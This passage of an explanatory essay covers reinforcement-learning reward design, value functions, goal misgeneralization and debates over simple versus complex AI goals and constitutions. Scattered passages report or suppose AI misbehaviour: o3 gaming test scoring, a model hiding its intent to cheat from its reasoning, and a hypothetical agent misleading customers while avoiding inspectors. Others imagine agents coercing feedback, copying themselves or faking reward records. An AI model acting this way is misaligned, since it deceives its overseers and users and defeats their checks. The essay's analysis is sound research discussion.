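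But a reward can be accurate on ordinary behavior and still be easy to exploit. Potentials helped the running robot because they kept it from repeatedly earning points by holding a pose. Answers to math problems are similarly hard to fake, because a model can do little to produce the correct number except work it out or guess it. Programming tests lose this protection when the agent can see or change them. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model tried to game the scoring in about 30% of runs on one set of tasks and 0.7% on another. In the first set, the model could usually see how the scoring worked. Hiding the tests also cut cheating to almost nothing in *ImpossibleBench*. A bank has the same advantage when it knows its regulator's formula.

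Stopping training early can limit the harm from a flawed reward. According to the *Nature* version of the R1 paper, DeepSeek's researchers used learned preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps, because longer training with them could lead to reward hacking. Gao and colleagues found that a penalty for moving too far from the original model worked much like stopping early, and didn't raise the gold score the model could reach at a given distance. Stopping at the right moment requires some measure of the true goal, which designers usually lack.

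## Training experiments: learned value functions

In a long task, the reward often comes too late to show which step mattered, so many agents use a value function to evaluate their steps before the result is available.

The standard way to learn one is temporal-difference learning. After each step, the agent moves its old estimate part of the way toward the reward it just got plus its estimate for the new situation:

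V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here, s is the old situation, s′ is the new one, r is the reward for the step, and γ is the discount factor. The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves. The part in brackets is the temporal-difference error.

Suppose a chess program gets a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, with a discount factor γ of 1 and a learning rate α of 0.1. It values its position at 0.60, loses a piece, and values the new position at 0.30. There is no reward yet, so the error is 0 + 0.30 − 0.60 = −0.30. The program multiplies this error by α and lowers its estimate for the earlier position by 0.03, to 0.57, before the game ends.

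### Trusting the estimate or waiting for the result

The program could instead wait until the game ends. If it happens to win, the error is 1 − 0.60 = +0.40, so its estimate rises to 0.64 even though it lost a piece. Such accidents average out over many games, so waiting adds no bias, but it adds a lot of variance.

A somewhat wrong estimate can be more accurate than the average of a few noisy results. Suppose a program estimates a 45% chance of winning after losing a piece, when the true chance is 30%. Its estimate has a lower expected squared error than the average result of nine games played from that position, but a higher one than the average of ten.

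Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, described a way to choose any mixture of the two. It adds up the errors after a move but shrinks the later ones:

credit for a move = δ₀ + (γλ)δ₁ + (γλ)²δ₂ + …

Here δ₀ is the error right after the move, δ₁ is the next error, and λ is a number from 0 to 1. Suppose the program's estimate goes from 0.60 to 0.30 to 0.40, and then it wins. The errors are −0.30, +0.10 and +0.60, so the credit for the move that lost the piece depends heavily on λ:

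| λ | Credit for the move |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.30 |
| 0.5 | −0.10 |
| 0.9 | +0.28 |
| 1 | +0.40 |

When λ is 0, the program adjusts each estimate toward only the next estimate, whereas when λ is 1, the later estimates cancel out and it adjusts each estimate toward the final result.

Schulman and colleagues tried this on simulated robots, using neural networks with over 10,000 parameters. A two-legged robot learned to run in less than six days of simulated time, and it learned best with λ between 0.96 and 0.99. With λ at 0, the bias was too large and performance was poor. In a standing-up task, 0.96 and 1 worked about equally well, but using a value function always helped. They consider bias the worse problem, because more data reduces variance, while a biased method can settle on a bad solution however much data it gets.

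The temporal-difference error is the original reward plus a potential-based bonus, with the value function as the potential. Adding such a bonus doesn't change which behavior is best. But when λ is below 1, the method discounts later errors more steeply, so an inaccurate value function can still mislead the agent.

### Planning less far ahead

Lowering the discount factor also reduces variance, and it provides one of the most direct tests of the trade-off between complexity and robustness. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) scored every agent with a discount factor of 0.99 but let the agents plan with a lower one.

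The researchers created 1,000 random worlds, each with ten situations and two actions. For each world, they generated data sets of 5, 10, 20 or 50 runs, and in each run an agent took ten random actions. A planner used this data to estimate how the world worked, then found the best policy (a rule for choosing an action in each situation) for the estimated world. The researchers then measured how well that policy did in the original world.

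As the planning discount factor γ rose from 0 to 0.99, the loss in the real world first fell and then rose. The best γ was higher with more data, but on average it stayed below about 0.65. By a common rule of thumb, an agent with discount factor γ plans about 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead. The agents therefore did best when they planned about three steps ahead or fewer, although the score counted rewards about 100 steps ahead.

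This is overfitting, as with the polynomials fitted to London's temperatures. Planning further ahead kept improving the policy's score in the estimated world even after it had begun to make the policy worse in the real one.

Jiang and colleagues also proved that a longer horizon gives the planner more policies to choose from. When γ is 0, only the immediate reward matters, so the same policy is best wherever the actions lead (if there are no ties). When γ is close enough to 1, at least 2⁸ = 256 of the 1,024 possible policies could be best in some world with the same rewards. They left open whether the number of policies that could be best grows gradually or jumps as γ increases. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports that it seems to grow gradually, which makes the discount factor a useful control.

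A planner with more information can look further ahead. In *POMRL* (2022), the best planning horizon grew as the learner had more data or gave more weight to a correct prior. Jiang and colleagues found that an agent could choose a good horizon by testing its plans on held-out data. No fixed horizon did as well across all sample sizes, so the agent benefited from adjusting how simply it planned.

The best horizon also depends on the task, as *On shallow planning under partial observability* (2024) argues for agents that can't observe everything. Short horizons can hurt performance when an agent has to gather information before acting. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) compares an ordinary planner with one that also values information. With γ at 0.99, the information-seeking planner succeeded 7 percentage points more often on a diagnosis task and 22 points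 more often on a gambling task. With γ at 0.9, the advantage disappeared because neither planner looked far enough ahead to benefit from repeated observations.

### Agents that use less information

The planning experiments mainly test robustness to noise. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *Robust Predictable Control*, tested robustness to change by training agents in one simulated environment and testing them in altered ones. They charged each agent for the information it took from its observations:

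adjusted reward = reward − price × (information used − information predicted)

Information the agent could already predict does not count toward its limit, so the agent has a reason to act in ways that make the future predictable. In a driving simulation, agents with a tight limit overtook fewer cars and stayed farther behind the car in front, since following closely requires constant attention.

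The limited agents were more robust. They did better than other agents when many of their observations were missing. A four-legged robot with limited information coped better when the researchers made its body heavier or the ground more slippery. It also stayed upright under deliberately harmful disturbances that flipped over robots using more information.

Of these experiments, this one probably best matches Sutskever's claim, including the drawback of simplicity. Eysenbach and colleagues report that agents using little information often earn less reward on the task they trained for, and they doubt that anyone can remove this drawback. They also found that limiting information let them choose a balance between performance and robustness.

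However, only the policy was simple in this sense. The agent also had a network that predicted the agent's next observation, and its value function could use all the information in the environment. A complex value function therefore helped train a simple policy. If evolution did something similar, simple behavior in an animal would be weak evidence that the signals that taught it were also simple.

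### Agents that act more randomly

An agent can also become more robust by learning several ways to do the same thing. In *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, Eysenbach and Levine (2021) trained a simulated robot arm to push a puck to a goal, then put a barrier in the way. An ordinary agent always used the same route and almost always hit the barrier. An agent that had received extra reward for varying its actions used many routes, some of which still worked.

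In another task, agents had to put a peg in a hole, and the researchers moved the hole in the direction that hurt each agent's performance most. Both kinds of agent succeeded nearly every time after very small moves. Only the agent with varied behavior succeeded when the hole moved 1.5 or 2 centimeters, and neither succeeded after larger moves.

Variety mainly protects against the worst case. Suppose there are four routes and a barrier blocks one at random. An agent that always uses the same route always succeeds if that route is open and always fails if it is blocked. An agent that picks routes at random succeeds 75% of the time whichever route is blocked. Averaged over the four barriers, both agents succeed 75% of the time, but an opponent who knows the fixed route can make the first agent fail every time.

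Eysenbach and Levine proved that training an agent to vary its actions protects it against certain changes in the environment and the reward. For changes in the environment, the guarantee applies to a more pessimistic version of the reward, which can be hard to calculate. In their experiments, a small bonus for varied actions gave little protection against larger disturbances.

The method is simpler than several others that train an agent against a simulated opponent, and it performed about as well or better in the paper's comparison. The resulting behavior isn't simple, though, because the agent learned more responses. This fits Ashby's law better than the idea that simple systems are robust. The agent also varied its behavior less near dangerous areas, so adding random noise to an ordinary agent didn't work as well.

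### Large networks that prefer simple functions

Researchers who train agents on control tasks used to keep their value networks small because larger ones often learned badly. Hojoon Lee, Dongyoon Hwang and colleagues (2024) addressed this in *SimBa* (short for "simplicity bias"). Their network puts its inputs on a common scale, limits the size of its internal signals, and gives information a direct path from input to output. Before training, it tends to produce smoother functions than a standard network.

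With this design, adding parameters made agents learn more from the same amount of experience. Putting the new network into a standard learning algorithm was enough to match or beat leading methods on several sets of simulated robot tasks. A successor, *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), also limits the size of the network's weights and reports leading results across 57 tasks.

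These results fit Wilson's advice to combine a flexible model with a soft preference for simple solutions. But the design choices also make training more stable, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from simplicity. The tests also mostly measured how fast agents learned a task, not how well they coped when the task changed.

### Do language models need a value function?

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so it may write thousands of tokens of reasoning before receiving any reward. PPO, a standard training method, uses a second network, called a value model, to estimate after each token what the final reward will be.

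In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), Zhihong Shao and colleagues at DeepSeek introduced GRPO, a training method that doesn't use a value model. The language model writes several answers to the same question, and GRPO compares each answer's score with the group's average. If right answers score 1, wrong ones score 0, and four of 16 are right, the average is 0.25. Every token in a right answer, including any false starts, then gets a credit of +0.75, and every token in a wrong one gets −0.25. GRPO also divides these credits by the group's standard deviation.

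GRPO does without a value model for two main reasons. A value model is usually about as large as the language model, so it takes a lot of memory and computing. It is also hard to train one to be accurate at every token when the reward comes only at the end. DeepSeek later used GRPO to train R1.

When Patel raised this difficulty, Sutskever said it showed a lack of faith in deep learning. He gave the example of a model that thinks for 1,000 steps before deciding that an approach won't work. A value function could then discourage the choice to try that approach, without waiting for a finished solution.

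Researchers at ByteDance tested this idea about seven months before the interview. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, trained a model with 32 billion parameters and tested it on problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest. These are the average percentages of problems it solved with different training methods:

| Training method | Learned value model? | Score |
|---|---|---|
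| Ordinary PPO | Yes | 5 |
| VAPO without pretraining the value model | Yes | 11 |
| VAPO with the same λ for both networks | Yes | 33 |
| GRPO | No | 47 |
| DAPO, an improved method without a value model | No | 50 |
| Full VAPO | Yes | 60 |

Ordinary PPO did far worse than the methods without a value model because its value estimates were bad from the start. They came from a network trained to score finished answers, not to predict how unfinished ones would turn out. The usual λ of 0.95 made this worse by shrinking the final reward's influence to about 0.6% over 100 tokens (0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006). The value model therefore learned almost entirely from its own mistaken estimates.

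VAPO first trains the value model on complete answers, a step that the survey *Reinforced MLLM* (2025) traces to an earlier method called VC-PPO. The value model then learns with λ at 1, so it depends on actual results. The language model uses a lower λ that rises with the length l of the answer:

λ = 1 − 1/(0.05 × l)

The rule adjusts the setting to the length of the answer, giving 0.98 for 1,000 tokens and 0.998 for 10,000. Removing this adjustment lowered the score from 60 to 45, so a single fixed setting was less robust to varied answer lengths than this slightly more complicated rule.

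The results support Sutskever's claim that value functions make training more efficient, provided they are good. VAPO matched DAPO's score in 60% as many training steps. It must have saved less than 40% of the computing, though, because it had to run and train the value model at each step. VAPO also included other changes, such as extra training on correct answers, which added about six points. Yue and colleagues didn't test their full method with only the value model removed, so the value model's own contribution is unknown.

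Sutskever's other claim, that anything done with a value function can be done without one, only more slowly, is harder to test. VAPO ended ten points above DAPO, but DAPO might have caught up with more training. In theory, he is right in many cases, because averaging enough results gives an accurate signal without a value function, but this could be too slow to be practical. If all 16 answers to a hard question are wrong, GRPO gets no training signal from them, whereas a value model trained on other questions might still identify where each answer went wrong.

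An agent that has never received a reward cannot learn a useful value function through ordinary temporal-difference learning. An evolved value function could avoid this problem because it would contain knowledge from earlier generations, but the advantage would come from that inherited knowledge rather than from having a value function.

The question remained open after VAPO. *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of VAPO* (2025) questions how accurate its value estimates can be on long reasoning problems and how well its gains carry over to unfamiliar problems. Later in 2025, the developers of the open models Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.2 described training with GRPO, which has no learned value function, while ByteDance used methods with and without one for Seed1.5-Thinking. The companies with the strongest models in late 2026 reveal too little about their training for outsiders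 to know whether they use learned value functions.

### Learning the wrong goal from the right reward

An agent can learn the wrong goal even when its reward is simple and correct. Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with a video game called CoinRun. The agent's only reward was for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level, still skillfully avoiding obstacles.

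Both goals fit the training data equally well. Suppose a value function gives one weight to being at the coin and another to being at the right-hand end. The two always occur together in training, so any weights that add up to 1 predict the reward perfectly. Ridge regression with a very small penalty would set each weight to 0.5. If someone then moves the coin, the agent values reaching the coin and reaching the empty end equally.

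A preference for simple functions might make this mistake more likely. "Go right" is a simpler rule than "find the coin and go to it", and it works just as well in the training levels. The preference that protects a learner from noise can also lead it to a rule that fails when the environment changes.

When the researchers placed the coin at random in only 2% of the training levels, the agent made the mistake much less often. The reward function was the same, so the improvement came entirely from the agent's more varied experience.

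CoinRun is only indirect evidence about value functions. The agent used its value function during training, but a separate policy network chose its actions, so the error could have been in either. An error in the value function is more directly dangerous in an agent that uses it to choose between plans. *Reward Function Design* points out that the reward function can correct such an agent only after it has carried out a plan, which is too late if the plan was to copy itself elsewhere or change its own reward function.

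Byrnes gives a human example in which most people would welcome the separation. Someone may avoid an addictive drug, even though it would be very rewarding, because they expect addiction to ruin their life. Some people with alcoholism take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, so in effect they change their own reward to match their values. The separation benefits the person, but it may not benefit a designer who wants an agent to follow a particular reward.

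Researchers have found the same problem in other experiments. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Rohin Shah and colleagues at DeepMind trained an agent alongside a partner that visited colored spheres in the correct order. The agent learned to follow the partner. When the researchers replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following and lost points.

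Karim Abdel Sadek, Matthew Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues tested a remedy in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025). It concentrates training on levels with high regret, where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. If only one level in 1,000 has its coin in an unusual place, an agent that always runs right loses at most 0.1% of its average score, so ordinary training gives it only a weak signal to change. But its regret on that level is as large as possible, so the new method would train on that level often. In small grid worlds, the method made agents more likely to pursue the intended goal, though not in every case. It only works if the level generator sometimes moves the coin.

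## Arguments over whether an artificial agent's goals should be few and simple

The CoinRun agent learned the wrong goal from a very simple reward, and elaborate rewards have failed in other ways. But those agents were small, and the debate is mostly about future agents that are far more capable, so both sides rely heavily on analogies and thought experiments.

### The case for simple goals

The argument from evolution has four premises:

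1. Evolution gave people a few broad emotional signals in a world very unlike the modern one.
2. These signals still guide people fairly well.
3. They do so because they are few and broad.
4. A capable artificial agent will also meet situations that its designers didn't foresee.

The conclusion is that designers should give the agent a few broad goals too. The first premise is uncertain because nobody knows how many innate drives people have, and hunger and addiction are evidence against the second. The third is the weakest because old emotions might still work thanks to good learning, culture or competition between drives. An engineer who copied only the emotions would have none of these.

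A short goal is also easier to inspect. A committee can debate every word of one sentence, but a list of 500 rules has 124,750 pairs that might conflict. However, designers may not be able to predict what an agent will do from a short goal. "Care about people" leaves open whether to tell a frightened patient the truth. "Never help anyone make a biological weapon" is about as short and much easier to test. Anthropic gives its Claude models a few such rules, called "hard constraints", for especially high-stakes behavior, and says that specific rules can make a model's actions more predictable and testable. Ease of inspection is therefore at least as good a reason to use narrow rules as to use broad goals.

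The remaining argument is that designers can overfit detailed goals to the cases they know. Anthropic gives the example of a rule that a model should always recommend professional help when someone discusses an emotional topic. The rule is sensible in many conversations, but a model that has to follow it even when it doesn't help the person might learn that it cares more about protecting itself from blame than about the person.

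This is a good reason not to add a rule for every past mistake, but it doesn't count against every long list, because designers may have good reasons for each entry that don't depend on a handful of cases.

### An AI that cares for sentient life

Sutskever proposed a broad goal of his own in the interview with Patel, saying companies should build an AI that is "robustly aligned to care about sentient life", meaning all beings that can feel. He suggested this might be easier than making an AI care about humans alone, because the AI itself will be sentient. People seem to model others with the same brain circuits they use to model themselves, since that is efficient, and he thinks human empathy for animals emerges from this.

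Nobody knows whether an AI will be sentient, and an agent can understand a feeling without caring about it. A good poker player models an opponent's fear to win money from it. Byrnes's account of learning, described earlier, also suggests that the resemblance between self and others may not be enough to make an agent care about others. Suppose an agent gets a negative reward when it is damaged but none when someone else is. At first it may react to both, but it will gradually learn to react only to its own damage, just as a person punished only for seeing spiders would stop worrying about hidden ones.

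Patel objected that most sentient beings will eventually be AIs. If there were 8 billion people and 8 trillion sentient AIs, people would make up about 0.1% of the total. An agent that gave every being equal weight might then sacrifice human interests for small benefits to AIs.

Sutskever granted that care for sentient life might not be the best criterion, but he thought it should be on a short list of ideas for companies to consider. He also thought that capping the power of the strongest AI would help, though he didn't know how to do it.

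He also warned that people might not like the results if a very powerful system single-mindedly pursued even a sensible goal like this. For example, an agent that cared only about preventing suffering might keep everyone sedated. He suggested that it might be better not to build a reinforcement learning agent in the usual sense. People tire of one reward and pursue another, and he described government as a never-ending fight between three parts. Both safeguards depend on several forces limiting one another, so they don't support giving an agent only one goal.

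### Complexity of value

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, is the best-known critic of simple goals. The argument can be put like this:

1. No short set of rules captures everything people care about.
2. A powerful agent will sacrifice anything its goals leave out whenever this helps it achieve them.
3. Losing even one important value can ruin the outcome.
4. So a powerful agent with a short list of goals is likely to produce a terrible outcome.

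LessWrong's *Complexity of value* distinguishes the complexity of human values from their fragility. It describes the values as having high Kolmogorov complexity, meaning that even the shortest program that could produce them would be long. Their fragility means that an agent with most of them could still bring about a bad outcome, just as dialing nine of a phone number's ten digits correctly doesn't connect you to someone 90% similar to your friend. For example, an agent that had every human value except novelty might create a future in which everyone replays a single optimal experience forever.

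Value can be complex without being fragile. Suppose people have ten equally important values, and an agent has 100 units of resources to spend on them but knows only nine of the values. It spends about 11 units on each of those and none on the tenth. If the total value is the sum of the square roots of the amounts, the agent achieves 30, about 5% less than the 31.6 achieved by an agent that knows all ten. But if the total is the product of the amounts, it is zero because the tenth amount is zero.

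Human values probably combine in both ways. Most people would accept a future with no chess, but not one in which nobody was conscious. A single omission of the second kind is enough for the argument to hold, and designers may not know in advance which omissions are of that kind.

One reply is that some values will appear without anyone specifying them. For example, an agent has a practical reason to seek novelty, because it will miss better ways to reach its goals if it never tries anything new. But this reason may disappear as the agent learns. In the worm world described earlier, the simulated bird benefited from a novelty bonus because its memory was poor. An agent that had learned everything it needed would have no practical use for novelty, though people might still want it.

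A better reply is that an agent can get information about human values from sources other than its stated goals. Yudkowsky, in *Complexity of value*, states the claim for an AI that must be complete when its designers finish it, with no further data from people. Those designers would have to put a large amount of information into its goals. But a language model has already been trained on a huge amount of text about what people value, so a short instruction could refer to this knowledge without repeating it. The remaining problem is that a model able to describe human values accurately won't necessarily act on them.

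### Rewards that judge only behavior

Byrnes thinks the usual kind of reward function is a bigger problem than its length. In *Reward Function Design*, he calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on an agent's visible actions and the state of the world. He says almost every reward function in research on reinforcement learning and language models is behaviorist, with exceptions such as rewards for curiosity. He argues that punishing an agent for lying looks the same as punishing it for getting caught, and that the agent will learn to avoid getting caught.

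Suppose an artificial salesperson gets 10 points for each sale and loses 50 if an inspector catches it misleading a customer. An honest pitch succeeds 40% of the time, so it averages 4 points. A misleading one succeeds 70% of the time and has a 5% chance of being caught, so it averages 7 − 2.5 = 4.5 points. Doubling the penalty would give the honest pitch the higher average, but only until the agent learned to keep its chance of being caught below 3%.

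According to Byrnes, human social drives work differently because they also respond to thoughts. Most people would refuse to vaporize a distant planet of peaceful aliens to get their spouse a bubble tea, even if nobody would ever know. His explanation is that merely thinking about the aliens' suffering is unpleasant, so there is a penalty even when nobody is checking. People also feel pride when they imagine how friends would see them, and he guesses that this may happen thousands of times a day.

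This argument favors neither simple nor complex goals. A reward based on an agent's thoughts might need only a few terms, but it would also need a reliable way to read those thoughts. The OpenAI model that learned to keep its intention to cheat out of its written reasoning shows one way that reading can fail. Byrnes has in mind a reward based on the agent's internal states, which might be harder to fool than one based on its written words.

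Human compassion is also an inconsistent model to copy. A commenter on Byrnes's work points out that for most of history almost nobody objected to slavery, including people who saw slaves suffer every day. The commenter thinks much of morality comes from culture and explicit reasoning. Byrnes's argument depends only on the weaker claim that some people are kind even when cruelty would benefit them.

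### Motivations fitted too loosely or too closely

Training gradually adjusts an agent's desires to match its reward function. Byrnes calls this sculpting and argues in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025) that it can go wrong in two ways. In under-sculpting, the desires stop changing too early and match the reward function too loosely. Over-sculpting makes them match so closely that the agent exploits every mistake in the reward function. If human feedback is part of the reward, the agent might coerce people into giving good feedback by kidnapping their families.

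Byrnes uses the word "overfitting" for over-sculpting, but he denies that it is mainly the textbook problem. More data reduces ordinary overfitting, but it would make the artificial salesperson more likely to mislead customers, because it would learn more accurately a reward that favors misleading them. Misleading people has only a half-point advantage, and individual results vary so much that the salesperson would need roughly 2,600 pitches of each kind to detect it reliably. With less data, it might stay honest by luck. In the terms of the earlier sections, the error is a bias in the reward.

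The usual remedies for overfitting, such as stopping training early or favoring simple solutions, work if the agent learns the intended goal before the loopholes. Byrnes doubts that it will. "Don't be misleading" may not be simpler than "don't get caught being misleading", since both require the agent to model what the other person believes. He thinks the agent would learn not to get caught first, because getting caught is directly connected to people getting annoyed.

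Byrnes suggests that the brain selectively stops updating some desires. In his account, a learned detector for other people updates when a person is present, but responds without updating when a person only comes to mind. Someone who gets away with cheating an absent friend therefore doesn't learn that the friend's feelings are unimportant. The idea is speculative, but it would explain how compassion can persist through many occasions when selfishness is rewarded.

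Stopping the updates also has dangers. Suppose engineers find the concept of "human flourishing" inside an AI, make it a very strong desire, and prevent it from fading. The AI could still meet cases the concept doesn't settle. Persuading an unhappy religious fundamentalist to give up their faith, for example, may fit some parts of flourishing and violate others. A person would keep thinking about it and draw on their social feelings. An AI without such feelings might form a preference almost at random. The result can also depend on which desires the AI learned first. Byrnes describes the choice between allowing the updates and stopping them as "pick your poison" and offers no solution.

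The same commenter thought that language models can already reason well about unfamiliar moral cases, using intuitions from their training. Byrnes accepts that today's language models are basically fine and attributes this to their imitation of human writing. He expects later systems to depend more on reinforcement learning, which would weaken the protection that imitation provides. This is a forecast about how companies will build AI, so neither side can settle it by looking only at current models.

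Readers have also objected that no reward expressed as a single number (a scalar reward) will be safe if a very capable agent optimizes it hard enough, because any gap between the number and what people want will eventually lead to an extreme result. On this view, designers also need to rely on training data, limits on the agent's actions, and tools for inspecting the agent.

Adding more goals doesn't answer the objection by itself, because an agent that weights ten goals and adds them up is still maximizing one number. The shape of the reward can matter more than the number of terms. A commenter on *Reward Function Design* proposes making the agent averse to risk with a formula of this kind:

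u = 1 − e^(−αw)

Here w is the amount the agent gets of whatever it wants, u is how much it values that amount, and α sets how quickly extra amounts stop mattering. If α is 1, a guaranteed payment of 1 unit has a value of 0.63, while a 50% chance of a billion units has a value of only 0.5, so the agent would rather do its job for the payment than gamble on seizing power. It would prefer the gamble if the chance of success rose above 63%, but raising the payment to 5 units would raise that threshold to over 99%.

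This very simple addition to a reward could restrain an agent whose other goals are badly wrong. The commenter goes too far in calling reward hacking impossible with it. The formula makes risky plans unattractive but doesn't deter a low-risk one, such as quietly faking the record of what the agent is owed.

### A single principle for a capable learner

One compromise is to give a capable learner a single general principle and let it work out the details. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) tested this at Anthropic with the principle "do what's best for humanity". They thanked Sutskever for emphasizing the similar idea that AI should love humanity.

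Constitutional AI trains a chatbot with a reward model in the usual way, except that a language model following written principles, rather than a person, chooses the better of two answers.

One study compared specific principles with general ones. The specific principles targeted five traits, such as a stated desire for power or self-preservation, with four principles for each. The general principles were nine ways of asking which answer was better for humanity.

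The reward model trained on the general principles did almost as well on some of the traits. It did worst on a stated desire for self-identity, which is less obviously connected to the good of humanity. On that trait, it scored the harmless answer higher only about 60% of the time. However, it was better at identifying ordinary harmful answers than a model trained on human judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness.

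The general principles seemed to work for these traits only at the largest of five model sizes, 175 billion parameters. This supports the idea that a short goal depends on a capable learner to fill in its meaning. The specific principles also worked much better at that size, so the length of the instructions doesn't fully explain the effect of model size.

When the researchers trained a chatbot with both the general principles and human judgments of helpfulness, it was about as helpful as one trained on Anthropic's usual constitution, and nearly as harmless. A chatbot trained with the principles but without those judgments became evasive after about 250 training steps and kept telling people to consult human experts. Training it to do what was "best for humanity" didn't make it useful, so it also needed helpfulness as a separate goal.

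The experiment is encouraging for short principles but doesn't completely isolate their effect. The researchers generated 97,706 training questions from the same five traits, so the questions pointed the model to known problems even when the principle didn't. They also mostly measured what models said, and a model that says it doesn't want power might still act differently when it controls something.

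Kundu and colleagues acknowledged that a short constitution leaves important moral questions to an opaque AI model. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) develops this concern. A model fills in the meaning of "good for humanity" from its training data, so it may favor perspectives that are common there, and people may find this hard to notice before they use the model. Zvi Mowshowitz makes a related point in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*. He imagines a rock inscribed with "DO THE RIGHT THING" and argues that anyone who fully understood those words wouldn't need the rock or any other rules.

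### Judgment and rules in current models

Anthropic has since moved from a list of short principles to a long explanation. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) generally favors cultivating good judgment in Claude models over having them follow clear rules, though it keeps a few hard constraints. One reason is that Anthropic considers Claude highly capable and compares it to an experienced professional who doesn't need a rigid checklist. The other is that training a model on even quite narrow behavior often has broad effects, so unexplained rules may generalize badly.

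Anthropic's constitution for Claude contains few strict rules but a great deal of guidance, and it runs to more than 20,000 words. Yuval Shany notes in the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* that many parts contain broad principles, but that the document also defines terms, ranks priorities and gives many examples. Anthropic calls it the final authority on its vision for Claude, though some specialized models don't fully fit it.

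OpenAI puts more emphasis on instructions and who may give them. The late 2025 versions of its Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, contain some rules that neither developers nor users can override and defaults that they can change. The model should pursue only goals that follow from the Spec and legitimate instructions, and must not adopt others for their own sake, such as preserving itself or enforcing the law. OpenAI still asks the model to use judgment about what people mean, but under these rules the model shouldn't pursue a broad goal such as Sutskever's on its own initiative.

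*C3AI* (2025) describes a way to select the most useful principles from a longer list. It reduced 58 of Anthropic's older principles to 15 and reports that a model trained on those 15 had better safety results while keeping strong general reasoning. This is some evidence that a shorter list can work well, but choosing the list required data, and it still included four principles on cultural sensitivity as well as broad ones such as "Humanity First".

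In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. The model then sometimes gave alarming answers to unrelated questions, such as that AIs should enslave humans. This didn't happen when the user in the examples had asked for insecure code for a class. The code was the same, so the apparent reason for writing it changed what the model learned. That supports Anthropic's view that explanations matter, although the experiment didn't compare rules with principles.

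Detailed documents don't remove the need for judgment either. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Jifan Zhang and colleagues gave 12 leading models situations in which two reasonable principles conflicted. The models' answers differed substantially in over 70,000 cases, and these disagreements often pointed to contradictions or gaps in the companies' documents. To compare detailed rules with explained principles directly, researchers would have to train one version of the same capable model on each, then test both in situations that neither document covers.

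### Did evolution succeed?

Patel suggested that old emotions might be an example of successful alignment. In his example, the brainstem produces a drive to mate with someone successful but has no information about what success means in the modern world. The cortex supplies that information, and the person still follows the drive. The same short signal therefore produces varied behavior, since success might mean good hunting in one society and a scientific career in another.

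Whether this counts as success depends on the standard:

| Standard | Who uses it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| People still follow their evolved drives | Patel | Largely a success |
| The drives still serve people well | Sutskever | A success, with exceptions such as hunger |
| People pursue reproduction itself | A designer in evolution's position | Often a failure |

People use contraception, and few men who could donate to a sperm bank do so. South Korea's fertility rate in 2024 was about 0.75 children per woman, below the roughly 2.1 a population needs to replace itself. If that continued, each generation would be little more than a third the size of the last. But there are more than 8 billion people, so human drives led to a great deal of reproduction until recently, even though few people made it their main goal.

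Yudkowsky and Byrnes judge an artificial agent by whether it does what its designers and other people would want, which is closest to the third standard. Evolution has no wishes, so nobody is disappointed when people choose smaller families. But an engineer who wanted an agent to protect people would be disappointed if it kept some of the feelings it was given but used them to choose other ends. Human approval is also too easy a test of human values, because people use those same values to judge.

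The analogy is also weaker if the agent is much more powerful than people. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* suggests that human honesty and helpfulness may rely on a balance of power. Most people have to live among others who can refuse to cooperate with them or punish them. An artificial agent with the same social drives might behave less well once it no longer needed people's help.
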